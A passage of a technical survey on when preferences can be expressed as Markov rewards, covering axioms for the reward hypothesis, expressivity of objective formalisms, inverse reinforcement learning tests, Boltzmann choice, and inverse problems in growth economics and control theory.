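Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds r and γ by asking about gambles. Suppose chocolate has utility 1 and getting nothing has utility 0. If someone finds an apple exactly as good as a 40% chance of chocolate, the reward for an apple is 0.4. If two apples in a row are as good as a 60% chance of chocolate, the second apple adds only 0.2, so the discount factor after an apple is 0.5. The algorithm only needs to ask about single steps and steps repeated twice. (If a step is worth nothing by itself, repeating it doesn't reveal its discount factor, and we have to follow it with something else.)

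The theorem has a proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step, so any dispute about it has to be about the assumptions and axioms.

### Stronger and weaker conditions

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier used a simpler axiom, memorylessness. It requires A to be at least as good as B exactly when t·A is at least as good as t·B. They prove that under this axiom each step has a reward and a positive multiplier, which may exceed 1. Two numbers per step are therefore enough to describe the preferences, instead of one for every trajectory.

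Bowling and colleagues show that, given the first four axioms, memorylessness is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference without the upper limit on γ. The equivalence fails if γ(t) is 0, because a step that ends the task makes all continuations equally good, even if one was better before the step was added. Shakerinava and colleagues later restated memorylessness to allow for such steps.

If γ is always 1, the fifth axiom is equivalent to another of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's axioms, additivity. Additivity implies that joining a better first part to a better second part gives a better whole, which memorylessness doesn't imply. Suppose one opening step gives a reward of 1 but halves the value of what follows, and another gives 0 and leaves that value unchanged. The step that halves is better by itself, but it totals 6 with a continuation worth 10, while the other totals 9 with a continuation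 worth 9.

Under the strongest axiom, path-obliviousness, only the start and end of a trajectory matter. This suits chess or freestyle swimming, but not figure skating. Each state then has a number, and a trajectory's utility is the last state's number minus the first's.

Pitis derived a similar formula from preferences over different objects, namely pairs of a starting state and a policy. The policy is included because an agent may risk disaster and escape it, and Pitis argues that we can't judge the decision to take that risk without knowing what the agent would have done if things had gone badly. If the preferences depend on the past, Pitis groups histories that end in the same state and lead to the same ranking of future plans, and treats each group as a new state. There may be infinitely many of these new states.

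Haskell's version of dynamic consistency requires the agent to rank plans the same way after it learns the result of its action, but Pitis's version doesn't.

### What each task violates

Bowling and colleagues apply their axioms to a few tasks in this table, and we can classify the others the same way.

| Task | What it violates | What restores a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer one of two policies that differ only where the agent never goes | Assumption 2 | Treat them as equal |
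| Always be able to return | Assumption 1 (the goal depends on the environment) | Let the agent observe the lock |
| Saver who abandons the plan | Assumption 1 (the preference changes with the date) | None; each date needs its own reward |
| Same action in every state | Fifth axiom | Record the first action |
| Committed saver | Fifth axiom | Record the date |
| Work and play with different discount factors | Fifth axiom | Record the changing weights |
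| Square-root utility of total winnings | Fifth axiom | Record the running total |
| Fetch the ore, then go to the market | Fifth axiom | Use a reward machine |
| Fairness in each history | Fifth axiom | Record each person's total |
| Fairness on average | Independence | None for the whole ranking |
| Variance penalty | Independence and the fifth axiom | None for the whole ranking |
| Cap on expected harm | Independence and continuity | Penalize recorded total harm instead |
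| Strict priorities | Continuity | Use a heavy weight, if only the best policy matters |
| Pitis's cliff walk | Only the constant discount factor | Let γ vary |
| Eventually reach the goal | Only a constant discount factor below 1 | Set γ to 1 before arrival and 0 afterwards |

In the two-state version of "same action in every state", the agent has to follow action 1 with action 1 and action 2 with action 2. But by the fifth axiom, putting a step first can shrink the difference between two continuations, not reverse it. Action 1 in the second state would have to be both better and worse than action 2. (Bowling and colleagues consider only one of the two first actions in their version, but the contradiction needs both.)

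If only the fifth axiom fails, enlarging the state always makes a Markov reward possible. The other four axioms guarantee that every history has a utility, so including the whole history in the state is enough if nothing smaller works.

Adding memory can't repair a failure of independence or continuity. Recording more of the past lengthens the description of each history, but it doesn't change the lotteries the agent can choose from or its preferences between them. The repairs in those rows either change the goal or no longer reproduce the whole ranking.

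The last row may seem to conflict with the proof that no discounted reward expresses "eventually reach the goal" for all transition probabilities. That proof assumes a constant discount factor below 1. Suppose instead that the agent gets 1 on arrival, with γ equal to 1 before that and 0 afterwards. The queue, which has a 1% chance of success per step, overtakes the jump's 0.9 after about 230 steps and stays ahead, so it ranks higher. (If two policies are both certain to arrive, this comparison may favor the faster one.)

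### What occupancies leave out

Many of these failures occur because, with a constant discount factor, a policy's value under a Markov reward is linear in the policy's occupancies. No linear function of the occupancies reproduces the rankings for fairness on average, a cap on expected harm or strict priorities.

Occupancies also leave out which actions occur together. Suppose two agents each alternate between the same two states, with two actions available in each. One tosses a coin at the start to choose an action, then takes it in both states forever. The other tosses a coin to choose its action in one state and always takes the opposite action in the other. They have the same occupancies, since both agents take each action with probability one half in each state, even though only the first agent ever repeats an action from one step to the next.

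We can express "repeat your action" as an ordinary expected utility by giving each history a utility and taking the average. But no function of these occupancies can express it, because they are the same for the two agents. If the state also records the previous action, the agents' occupancies differ and a Markov reward can assign them different values.

### A comparison of seventeen formalisms

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 formalisms for specifying an objective. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. They determine whether the first formalism can express the second for all 289 ordered pairs, using constant discount factors wherever a formalism discounts.

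Part of their ordering closely follows the axioms. Each formalism in this table can express everything that those above it can, and the second column gives a ranking that the formalism directly above can't always express.

| How it ranks policies | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Markov reward | |
| Reward machine | Ore before market |
| Expected value of any number assigned to each history | Eventually reach the goal |
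| Any number assigned to the distribution over histories | At least a 50% chance of some outcome, with no credit for more |
| Any ordering of distributions over histories | Strict priorities |
| Any ordering of policies | Differences in states the agent never reaches |

The formalism in the third row corresponds to the first four axioms. If only finitely many histories are possible, it can fail to express a preference over lotteries only when that preference violates independence or continuity.

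Other formalisms have different strengths. Temporal logic can express "eventually reach the goal", but it can't put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment, because each policy either satisfies the formula or doesn't. Long-run average reward can rank all three, but it ignores differences that appear only early in a history. Reward machines can detect early differences, but the value they assign to a policy changes only slightly when the policy changes slightly. They therefore can't express "eventually press the button", because raising the probability of pressing at each step from zero to any positive number turns certain failure into certain success.

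Some of the equivalences in this ordering have little practical use. For example, Subramani and colleagues prove that a single Markov reward can express any utility over histories if we can apply an arbitrary function to its return. They choose a discount factor small enough that the return encodes the whole history, like the digits of a decimal number, and the function then decodes it. A real computer would run out of precision. They also suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general.

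The restriction to stationary policies also matters. Among these policies, an ordering of occupancies can express everything a reward machine can, but this is no longer true if agents can have memory, as the example of the two coin-tossing agents shows.

### Whether goals have to satisfy the axioms

Bowling and colleagues don't count a task that breaks the axioms, such as a cap on expected harm, as a goal. They acknowledge that people's choices often violate expected utility theory, but reply that having a goal is different from how people behave when pursuing it.

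They also have a more specific argument against caps on expected harm, based on an axiom they call sequential consistency. Under this axiom, the best way to continue from a given history shouldn't depend on pasts that could have happened but didn't. Independence implies sequential consistency, which they think is much harder to reject than independence. A cap violates it, as we saw with the agent whose permitted move on the left depended on whether it might have started on the right.

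If we count something as a goal only when it satisfies the axioms, the reward hypothesis becomes true by definition. Bowling and colleagues claim only to have stated what the hypothesis requires, not to have confirmed it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis as one of the field's dogmas, although Abel is also a coauthor of Bowling's theorem. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* warns that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't show that Markov rewards can express every reasonable preference.

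The fifth axiom is the least convincing as a requirement of rationality. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue that if the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything needed to compare futures. But a goal that depends on the past, such as eating a different lunch from yesterday's, needn't be irrational. For such goals, they suggest adding past information to the state.

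Completeness is also doubtful, but this matters little in practice, because a designer who has no view about some pairs of policies can accept any reward that ranks the other pairs correctly.

Independence is harder to give up, though there are reasonable exceptions. A parent with one toy and two children may prefer tossing a coin to choosing either child. A defender of independence can reply that the toss is part of the history, so winning the toy in a fair toss is a different outcome from being given it. This saves the axiom but has the same drawback as adding to the state. If we can always describe the outcomes in more detail, it is hard to find a preference that violates independence.

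Abel and Ho compare a reward to a sentence's syntax, and the preference it induces to the sentence's meaning. Two rewards can express the same goal, just as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event. For example, a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might add a reward for each day's improvement. This preserves the original goal only if the runner also loses reward for getting slower. Otherwise, the best plan is to get slower and improve again, over and over.

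On this view, the axioms describe what one notation can express. Abel and Ho suggest that the field arguably chose its rules for combining rewards because they make values easy to compute, and they leave open which axioms goals should satisfy. The fifth axiom fits this explanation well, since it lets an agent compare future plans without remembering how it reached the current state. Engineers have good reason to prefer a Markov reward for this convenience, but it is no reason to think that every goal must have one.

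## Testing a recorded policy for optimality

Suppose an observer knows the environment and has recorded what an agent does in every state. The agent's policy always maximizes some Markov reward, because every policy is optimal under the zero reward. A policy can therefore fail a test for optimality only if we exclude degenerate rewards, for example by requiring the policy to be strictly optimal.

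### A condition for state-only rewards

Ng and Russell described all the rewards that make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). For state-only rewards, their condition fits on one line. To keep the notation short, we rename the actions so that the policy takes action a₁ in every state. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let P_a be the table of transition probabilities under action a, with one row for each current state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

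(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every state.

We can read this from right to left. The inverse (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ equals I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² + …, so its entry for states s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. Multiplying these visits by the rewards gives V, the policy's value from each starting state. P_a₁V is then the expected value of the next state if the agent follows the policy, and P_aV is the expected value of the next state if it takes action a once and then returns to the policy. The first minus the second, multiplied by γ, is the expected discounted reward the agent loses by deviating once.

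The reward for the current step doesn't appear in the inequalities, because a state-only reward is the same whichever action the agent takes. We don't need to check longer deviations, because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in a single state. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the inequalities are strict exactly when the policy is the only optimal one.

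The condition is linear in R, so an observer can search for suitable rewards with a linear program. Many rewards usually satisfy it. Ng and Russell suggest choosing one with a large margin.

### Which of the four policies pass

Let x be the reward for a step in room A and y the reward for a step in room B. An agent that settles in A makes 10 discounted visits to A if it starts there. If it starts in B, it makes 1 visit to B and 9 to A. So V(A) = 10x and V(B) = 9x + y. Deviating once puts the agent in B on the next step instead of A, which costs V(A) − V(B) = x − y before discounting. The same calculation for the other policies gives this table:

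| Policy | Cost of deviating in A | Cost of deviating in B | Strictly optimal if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | x − y | x − y | x > y |
| Settle in B | y − x | y − x | y > x |
| Always stay | 10(x − y) | 10(y − x) | Never |
| Always switch | (y − x)/1.9 | (x − y)/1.9 | Never |

Always staying is optimal only if A is at least as good as B when the agent is in A, and B is at least as good as A when the agent is in B. Both conditions can hold only if the two rooms give the same reward. Always switching is also optimal only if the rewards are equal.

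If we draw x and y at random between −1 and 1, settling in A is optimal with probability one half, and always staying is optimal with probability zero. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) also gives a two-state example in which one deterministic policy is optimal for a larger set of state-only rewards than another.

Restricting rewards to depend only on the state rules out far more policies in a larger building. Suppose there are ten rooms and the agent can stay where it is or move to any other room in one step, which gives it ten billion deterministic policies. Under a state-only reward, the best next room is the same wherever the agent is now, so only ten policies can be strictly optimal, one for each room the agent could always choose. If the building were instead a tree, with only one way into each room, a state-only reward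 could make any choice of branches strictly optimal by rewarding the rooms along them.

If the reward can depend on the action, all four policies in the two-room world pass the test, because each has a policy-matching reward. A bonus for each switch matches always switching, and a penalty for each switch matches always staying. These two policies fail only when the reward cannot depend on the action, and adding one number to the reward, the bonus or penalty per switch, is enough to make either one pass.

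### Different choices in the same room

A strictly optimal policy takes only one action in each state. If an agent stays in room A on one visit and leaves on another, no Markov reward on rooms makes its behavior strictly optimal, even if the reward depends on the action. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten actions starting from A, we found that only three can be strictly optimal under some Markov reward. If the reward can depend only on the room, switching rooms all ten times is also ruled out, which leaves two. An agent that chooses at random would produce one of these two about once in 500 attempts.

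The observer could reply that the agent is indifferent between its actions in A. That is possible if rewards depend on actions. For example, a reward of −1 for leaving B and 0 for everything else makes the agent indifferent in A but not in B. It is not possible with a state-only reward, because in both rooms the agent chooses between being in A next and being in B next. If it is indifferent in one room, it is also indifferent in the other, and the reward is degenerate.

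### Swapping the buttons

Another kind of test changes the environment, as in Alice's example with the numbered buttons. An agent presses button 1 ("stay") in room A and button 2 ("switch") in room B, so it settles in A. The experimenter then swaps the effects of the buttons. If the agent presses the same buttons as before, it now settles in B.

Alice found that no single state-only reward makes those presses strictly optimal in both environments. If the agent instead changes which buttons it presses and settles in A again, x > y explains all its behavior.

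There are four deterministic policies before the swap and four after it, which makes 16 combinations. The number that a single reward can make strictly optimal depends on what the reward can depend on:

| Reward depends on | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|
| Room | 2 |
| Room and next room | 4 |
| Room and button | 14 |
| Room, button and next room | 16 |

When the reward depends on the room and the button, the two combinations that fail are staying in every room and switching in every room, each both before and after the swap. To stay in every room, the agent presses button 1 before the swap and button 2 afterwards. Before the swap, according to the table of occupancies, always staying has a higher value than always switching only if the rewards for button 1 in the two rooms add up to more than those for button 2. After the swap, the reverse must hold.

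When the reward also depends on the next room, the test can't fail. Before the swap, pressing button 1 in A never led to B, so the agent's earlier behavior doesn't limit the reward for that transition. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves more generally that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, we can give the actions any expected rewards in the new environment without changing their expected rewards in the old one.

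Psychologists use a similar test to distinguish goals from habits. In a devaluation experiment, the experimenter makes a rewarding outcome unrewarding and watches whether the animal changes its behavior. Abel and Ho, citing work by Dickinson from 1985, give the example of moving the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops going to the old location, that is evidence it had a goal, since a rat acting from habit would keep going. Moving the water changes where a route leads, so it resembles swapping the buttons. A habit behaves like a reward for the action itself, which is why "room and button" rewards can explain an agent that keeps pressing the same buttons.

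The result also depends on what the agent knows. An agent that hasn't noticed the swap will keep pressing the same buttons, whatever its goal. But after long practice, even an agent that only repeats actions that were rewarded in the past will learn the new buttons. The test is most informative when the agent has learned about the change but hasn't had time to form new habits.

### Measuring a reward with many environments

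In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh ask how much an experimenter could learn about an agent's reward by choosing the environments it acts in. They assume that the reward is fixed and depends only on the state, and that the agent acts optimally in every environment. The experimenter can never determine the reward's scale or a constant added to it, but can determine everything else about the reward in a few experiments if allowed to choose any transition probabilities.

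The procedure starts with pairs of states between which the agent can stay or switch, as in our two rooms. Its choice shows which state in each pair gives more reward. One experiment can compare many pairs at once, so each round halves the candidates for the best state until one is left. The same method finds the worst state. In each remaining state, the experimenter then lets the agent choose between staying there forever and a gamble that sends it to the best or worst state forever. Adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent shows where the state's reward lies between the two extremes. With 64 states, this takes six experiments to find the best state, six to find the worst, and ten more to place all the others to within a thousandth of the range.

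Real experimenters can't send an agent wherever they like, so Amin and Singh also study an experimenter who can only put up walls in a ten-by-ten maze. In their simulations, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best method that used a single maze had an average error of more than 5 on its worst square. They prove that an experimenter who always picks the maze expected to rule out the most rewards needs close to the minimum number of mazes.

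An efficient method for measuring a reward can fail to detect that no such reward exists. Suppose an agent prefers room A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no state-only reward can explain. In a knockout, the experimenter compares A with B, then compares the winner, A, with C, and concludes that C is the best room. Only a third comparison, between B and C, would expose the contradiction. The experimenter therefore has to include some comparisons whose results would follow from the earlier ones if a reward existed.

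### When choices are noisy

People rarely make the same choice every time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists account for this by assuming that the agent sees something the observer doesn't. A commuter may drive one day and take the bus another because of an errand that doesn't appear in the data. Each action's reward therefore includes a random amount, called a shock, which the agent sees before choosing. The agent always takes the action that is best for it at that moment, but its choices look random to the observer.

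If the shocks are independent and follow a particular bell-shaped curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Here Q(s, a) is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of what follows, and λ measures the size of the shocks. In machine learning, the same formula usually comes from entropy regularization, which adds λ times the entropy of the agent's choice to the reward at each step. Entropy measures how random the choice is. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person would care about this, but the two models predict the same behavior. In both, the value of a state is

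V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

where the sum runs over the actions, and the probability of action a is exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this model fits any policy π that gives every action some probability, at any discount factor below 1. We can choose any number v(s) for each state and set

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

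To check this, suppose that v(s) is the value of each state. Then Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] = λ log π(a | s) + v(s). Substituting this into the formula for V(s) gives v(s), because the probabilities π(a | s) add up to 1. The probability of action a is then exp(log π(a | s)) = π(a | s).

For example, suppose an agent stays put 80% of the time when it is in room A and 50% of the time when it is in room B. With λ = 1 and v = 0, the rewards are log 0.8 = −0.22 for staying in A, log 0.2 = −1.61 for leaving A, and log 0.5 = −0.69 for either action in B. In each room, the average reward and the entropy bonus add up to zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one room to the other. This reward is just the agent's choice probabilities on a log scale, and it is the noisy version of the policy-matching reward.

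Each choice of v also gives a different reward, apart from constants. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but a policy has only n(k − 1) free numbers, which leaves n undetermined. Economists knew of this problem well before machine learning researchers took it up. Rawat and Rust cite Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994), and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), among others.

A common solution in economics is to assume that we know the reward for one action in every state, for instance that not buying anything is worth zero. Exactly one reward then fits each policy, so we know which reward to report. But since some reward fits every policy, a fit doesn't show that the agent is maximizing one. If the assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the recorded behavior perfectly but may make bad predictions about a new environment.

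### What remains testable under noise

Once the model allows noise, an agent can stay on one visit and leave on the next without contradicting it. But the model still treats the shocks as independent from one step to the next. Suppose an agent switches rooms on every third step for 30 steps. The model can easily fit its overall switching rate of one third. But if its ten switches fell at random, the chance of such regular spacing would be about one in ten million. The observer can then reject the model, but this shows only that the agent's choices depend on something besides the room, such as a step count.

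The test is stricter for a state-only reward. Cao and colleagues prove that such a reward exists exactly when a certain system of linear equations has a solution, and the system usually has more equations than unknowns. In the two-room world, it has a solution only if the agent chooses to be in A next with the same probability from both rooms. Our agent stayed in A 80% of the time but left B for A only 50% of the time, so no state-only reward fits it.

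Changing the environment also helps, even if the reward can depend on the action. Cao and colleagues show that if two environments differ in the right way in their transition probabilities or discount factors, then either no reward fits the behavior in both, or the reward is unique up to a constant. Swapping the buttons is enough of a difference. The observer multiplies the odds of pressing button 1 in room A by the odds of pressing it in room B. For a reward to fit both environments, this product must be the same before and after the swap, because button 1 always leads to different rooms from A and from B, and any advantage of one room over the other cancels out.

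If an agent in either room stays there 80% of the time, both before and after the swap, the product falls from 4 × 4 = 16 to 1/16, and no reward defined on rooms and buttons fits its behavior. If the agent instead presses each button as often as before in each room, the product doesn't change, so a reward for pressing buttons can still explain a noisy habit.

### Taking an option away

The observer can also change which actions are available. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives axioms for the rule that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), which researchers call Boltzmann choice or softmax. An entropy bonus seems to violate the independence axiom, because it makes a random choice between two equally good actions worth more than either one. Pitis avoids this by applying independence only to chance events in the environment and using separate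 axioms for the agent's own choices:

- The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their Q-values.
- An action's probability depends only on how much the agent would lose if that action weren't available.
- Better actions have higher probabilities, and improving an action never makes the agent worse off.

These axioms, together with expected utility and dynamic consistency, hold exactly when the agent uses Boltzmann choice and values each state by the formula for V(s) above.

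The exponential form follows from the axiom about ratios. Suppose action a is better than b by d₁, and b is better than c by d₂. Then a is better than c by d₁ + d₂, and the ratio for a and c is the product of the other two ratios. The function that turns differences into ratios must therefore turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do so are exponentials. The argument needs at least three actions.

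Suppose room A also has a bell, and the agent rings it 50% of the time, stays 30% and switches 20%. If the experimenter removes the bell for one step, the agent should stay 60% of the time and switch 40%, because the ratio of staying to switching must remain 3 to 2. Pitis recommends checking a ratio like this as a practical test. The test must change the available actions, because we could fit any three probabilities over a fixed set. The rewards for staying and switching must also be the same with and without the bell, because an observer who treated "A without the bell" as a new state with its own rewards could fit any result.

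The bell should disappear for only one step. If it disappears permanently, staying in A may become less attractive because the agent can't ring the bell later either, and the ratio could change without violating any axiom.

The axiom about losing an action adds a prediction about the other room. When an action chosen with probability p is removed, the loss is −λ log(1 − p), which is λ log 2 for the bell. If an agent in B knows that the bell will be missing on the next step, its odds of going to A should fall by about 46% when γ is 0.9. An agent that valued A at the plain average of its actions' values would generally react differently, and it wouldn't react at all if all the actions in A were equally good.

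An agent can fail these tests and still be trying to maximize a reward. Suppose it takes the best action 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With two other actions, each has a probability of 15%. If we remove one, the other's probability rises to 30%, and the ratio of the best action's probability to the remaining one's falls from about 4.7 to 2.3. The test correctly rejects Boltzmann choice, even though the agent has a reward and usually acts on it.

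Near-duplicate actions cause a different problem. Suppose an agent stays half the time, and we add a second "switch" button that does the same thing as the first. Under Boltzmann choice, the agent will now stay only a third of the time, whereas most people would ignore the extra button. Pitis describes a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Boltzmann choice gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%. A standard remedy in economics is to model the agent as first choosing a group of similar actions, then choosing an action within it. The observer has to decide on the groups before running the test, since groups chosen afterwards could explain away many failures.

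## What a restricted reward form rules out in economics and control

Economists and control engineers tested whether restricted rewards could account for behavior long before anyone did so for finite MDPs. They study continuous quantities, such as an economy's capital or an aircraft's angle. Growth theorists require the reward to be concave, and engineers usually require the cost to be quadratic. Either restriction can rule out a lot of behavior or very little, depending mainly on how heavily the agent discounts the future.

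### Choosing next year's capital

In growth theory, a planner starts each year with capital x and chooses next year's capital y. The economy consumes what the planner doesn't set aside, so the year's reward depends on both x and y. The planner maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards by following some rule y = h(x). We can measure capital on a scale from 0 to 1.

Without further restrictions, the reward −(y − h(x))² makes any rule h strictly optimal at any discount factor, because this reward is 0 when the planner follows the rule and negative otherwise. This is the policy-matching reward for continuous choices.

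Growth theorists exclude most rewards of this kind by requiring the reward to be concave in x and y together. Halfway between any two pairs (x, y), the reward must be at least the average of the rewards at those pairs. If the graph of h isn't a straight line, it contains two points whose midpoint is not on the graph. The matching reward is 0 at both points and negative at the midpoint, so it isn't concave. If the graph is a straight line, the matching reward is concave, so the requirement doesn't exclude it.

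A planner with a concave reward can still behave very erratically. Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986), in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, proved that any twice differentiable rule is optimal for some concave reward if the discount factor is small enough. One such rule is h(x) = 4x(1 − x), a standard example of chaos. Two economies that start at 0.300 and 0.301 and follow this rule are at about 0.45 and 0.72 after eight years.

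The following reward shows how such a construction can work for this rule:

−x² + γy² − ⅛(y − 4x(1 − x))²

The last term is the matching reward with a small weight. The first two terms don't affect which rule is best, because they cancel over time like the degenerate reward built from room numbers. But −x² adds concavity, which makes up for the curve in h. The price is the term γy², which bends the wrong way, so γ has to be small. With these weights, the reward is concave for every γ up to 1/24, or about 0.042. (Adding a large multiple of x − γy, which cancels in the same way, makes the reward increase with today's capital and decrease with the amount set aside, as growth models usually require.)

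Boldrin and Montrucchio's construction for this rule used a discount factor of about 0.01, so next year's reward counted about 1% as much as this year's. Mitra and Sorger (1999), in *Rationalizing Policy Functions by Dynamic Optimization*, later found a more general condition. If a rule never increases the distance between two levels of capital by more than a factor of L, then some concave reward makes it optimal at any discount factor up to 1/L². For 4x(1 − x), L is 4, so discount factors up to 1/16 are possible.

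Some saving rules aren't optimal for any reward of this kind, whatever the discount factor. If the planner's value function is strictly concave, as growth theorists usually assume, the optimal rule is continuous. A planner who saves very little below some threshold and a great deal just above it therefore isn't maximizing any such reward.

### How patient a chaotic planner can be

Boldrin and Montrucchio's theorem left open whether a patient planner could behave chaotically. In the early 1990s, the economist Gerhard Sorger showed that the rule 4x(1 − x) can be optimal under a concave reward only if the discount factor is below 0.5.

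This limit can be derived by counting histories. Suppose an observer can measure capital only to a limited precision. Under 4x(1 − x), the number of histories they can tell apart roughly doubles with each year they watch. (The logarithm of this growth factor is the rule's topological entropy, a common measure of complexity.) *Some notes on discount factor restrictions for dynamic optimization problems* (Sorger, 2008) reviews several proofs that under an optimal rule this number can grow by at most a factor of 1/γ per year, so a factor of 2 requires γ to be at most 1/2. Sorger also proves that if the value function is smooth enough, the limit on growth is 1/√γ, which lowers the maximum γ for this rule to 1/4.

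Other work studied cycles, where capital returns to its starting level after a fixed number of years. Cycles of three years got the most attention because a continuous rule that has one also has cycles of every other length. An early result showed that such a cycle requires a discount factor below 0.618. Sorger lowered this bound to 0.5478 in *Period Three Implies Heavy Discounting* (1994), which corresponds to a discount rate above 82% per year. By then, other economists had built examples with discount factors of around 0.36, so the true limit had to lie between that value and Sorger's bound.

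No concave reward produces a cycle of three when the discount factor is at or above the square of (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.382, but at any lower discount factor some concave reward does. Mitra (1996), in *An exact discount factor restriction for period-three cycles in dynamic optimization models*, and Nishimura and Yano (1996) both found this threshold.

### Why a cycle of three needs impatience

The proof that nothing higher is possible is short. Let the price of capital at x be the rate at which the planner's discounted total increases as capital is added. Concavity makes this price fall as capital rises. Define the separation between any two levels of capital as the difference in their amounts times the difference in their prices.

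At an optimal choice, the slope of the yearly reward in x is the price at x, and its slope in y is −γ times the price at y. A concave function's slopes fall as we move along it, so if we compare two optimal choices, multiply each change in slope by the corresponding change in amount, and add the two products, the total can't be positive. This works out to

γ · (separation next year) ≤ separation this year

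so one year can increase a separation by at most a factor of 1/γ. (Sorger proves a version that also covers value functions with kinks.)

Now suppose capital moves from a to b to c and back to a, one step each year, with a < b < c. Capital levels a and b become b and c after one year, and after two years they become c and a, which span the whole range. If we scale the separation of a and c to 1, the separation of b and c must be at least γ, and that of a and b at least γ².

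But both smaller gaps have to fit inside the range. If b divides the range of amounts into fractions s and 1 − s, and the range of prices into t and 1 − t, the two separations are st and (1 − s)(1 − t). Their square roots add up to at most 1, because √(st) is at most the average of s and t, and similarly for the other. Therefore

γ + √γ ≤ 1

which holds only up to γ = 0.382. A cycle that runs in the other direction gives the same limit.

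A cycle of two has no such limit, because the pair a and b becomes the pair b and a, so the separation between them never has to grow. Sorger also applies the inequality to cycles of four and finds that the limit depends on the order of the levels. In this table, 1 is the lowest level of capital in the cycle, and reversing high and low doesn't change the limits.

| Order of levels in the cycle | Possible discount factors |
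|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Any below 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Below 0.382 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | At most 0.296 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | At most 0.172 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | At most 0.172 |
| 1, 4, 2, 3 | Any below 1 |

The last cycle alternates between a low pair of levels and a high pair. If the two levels in each pair are close together, no separation has to grow much. Sorger proves that cycles of length 8, 16 and every higher power of two are also possible at discount factors as close to 1 as we like.

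The same inequality nearly settles the case of 4x(1 − x). Capital of 0 stays at 0, while a very small amount of capital roughly quadruples. If the value function has a continuous, non-zero second derivative at 0, the difference in price also roughly quadruples, so the separation grows by a factor of about 16. The discount factor can then be at most 1/16, which is also the limit in Mitra and Sorger's condition.

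### Several kinds of capital

The limits on cycles of three and four all assume a single kind of capital. Suppose there are two, such as buildings and machines, and plot their amounts as a point in a plane. Each year, the planner's rule rotates the point by 120 degrees around a fixed center, so it returns to its starting position after three years. This rule is linear, so its matching reward is concave, and the rule is strictly optimal at every discount factor.

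An observer who records only the buildings sees an ordinary cycle of three levels. A suitable center, radius and starting angle can produce any three levels. So even an observer who is sure that the planner is patient can explain the cycle by assuming a second kind of capital that they can't see.

Growth theorists had long known that under a fixed, strictly concave reward, a sufficiently patient planner ends up close to a steady state. The turning rule is consistent with this because its matching reward isn't strictly concave, and any strictly concave reward that produces the same cycle has to change as the discount factor approaches 1.

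The number of distinguishable histories is still limited when there are several kinds of capital, but the limit is weaker because each kind could follow its own chaotic rule.

Particular models rule out more than the general theorems do. Deng, Khan and Mitra (2020), in *Exact parametric restrictions for 3-cycles in the RSS model*, give exact conditions for three-period cycles in a well-known two-sector model, which involve labor productivity and the rate at which capital wears out as well as the discount factor.

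### Kalman's question

Control engineers look for rules that keep a system near a target. Suppose x is the distance from the target, u is the control, and

dx/dt = x + u

Without control, x grows exponentially. A linear feedback rule u = −kx, with gain k, pushes back in proportion to the distance from zero. Under this rule, dx/dt = (1 − k)x, so the rule stabilizes the system, returning x to zero, if and only if k is above 1.

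A common way to choose the gain is to minimize the total of qx² + u² over time, where q is the weight on being off target relative to effort. In 1964, the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked the inverse question of which linear feedback rules minimize some total of this form. Bellman and Kalaba had posed a similar problem and solved some simple cases in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963). *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) places Ng and Russell's work on MDPs in the same line of research.

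For our system, we can answer the question by rewriting the cost:

qx² + u² = (u + kx)² − d(kx²)/dt + (q − k² + 2k)x²

If q = k² − 2k, the last term disappears. Provided that x returns to zero, the middle term adds up to k times the square of the starting distance, whatever the control. The remaining term, (u + kx)², is smallest when u = −kx at every moment.

A gain of 3 is therefore optimal when q is 3. But a gain of 1.5 needs q = −0.75, which would reward the controller for being off target. For any q of 0 or more, the best gain is 1 + √(1 + q), which is at least 2. Gains between 1 and 2 stabilize the system but are not optimal for any cost of this form with q ≥ 0, so an observer who measures a gain of 1.5 can reject all such costs.

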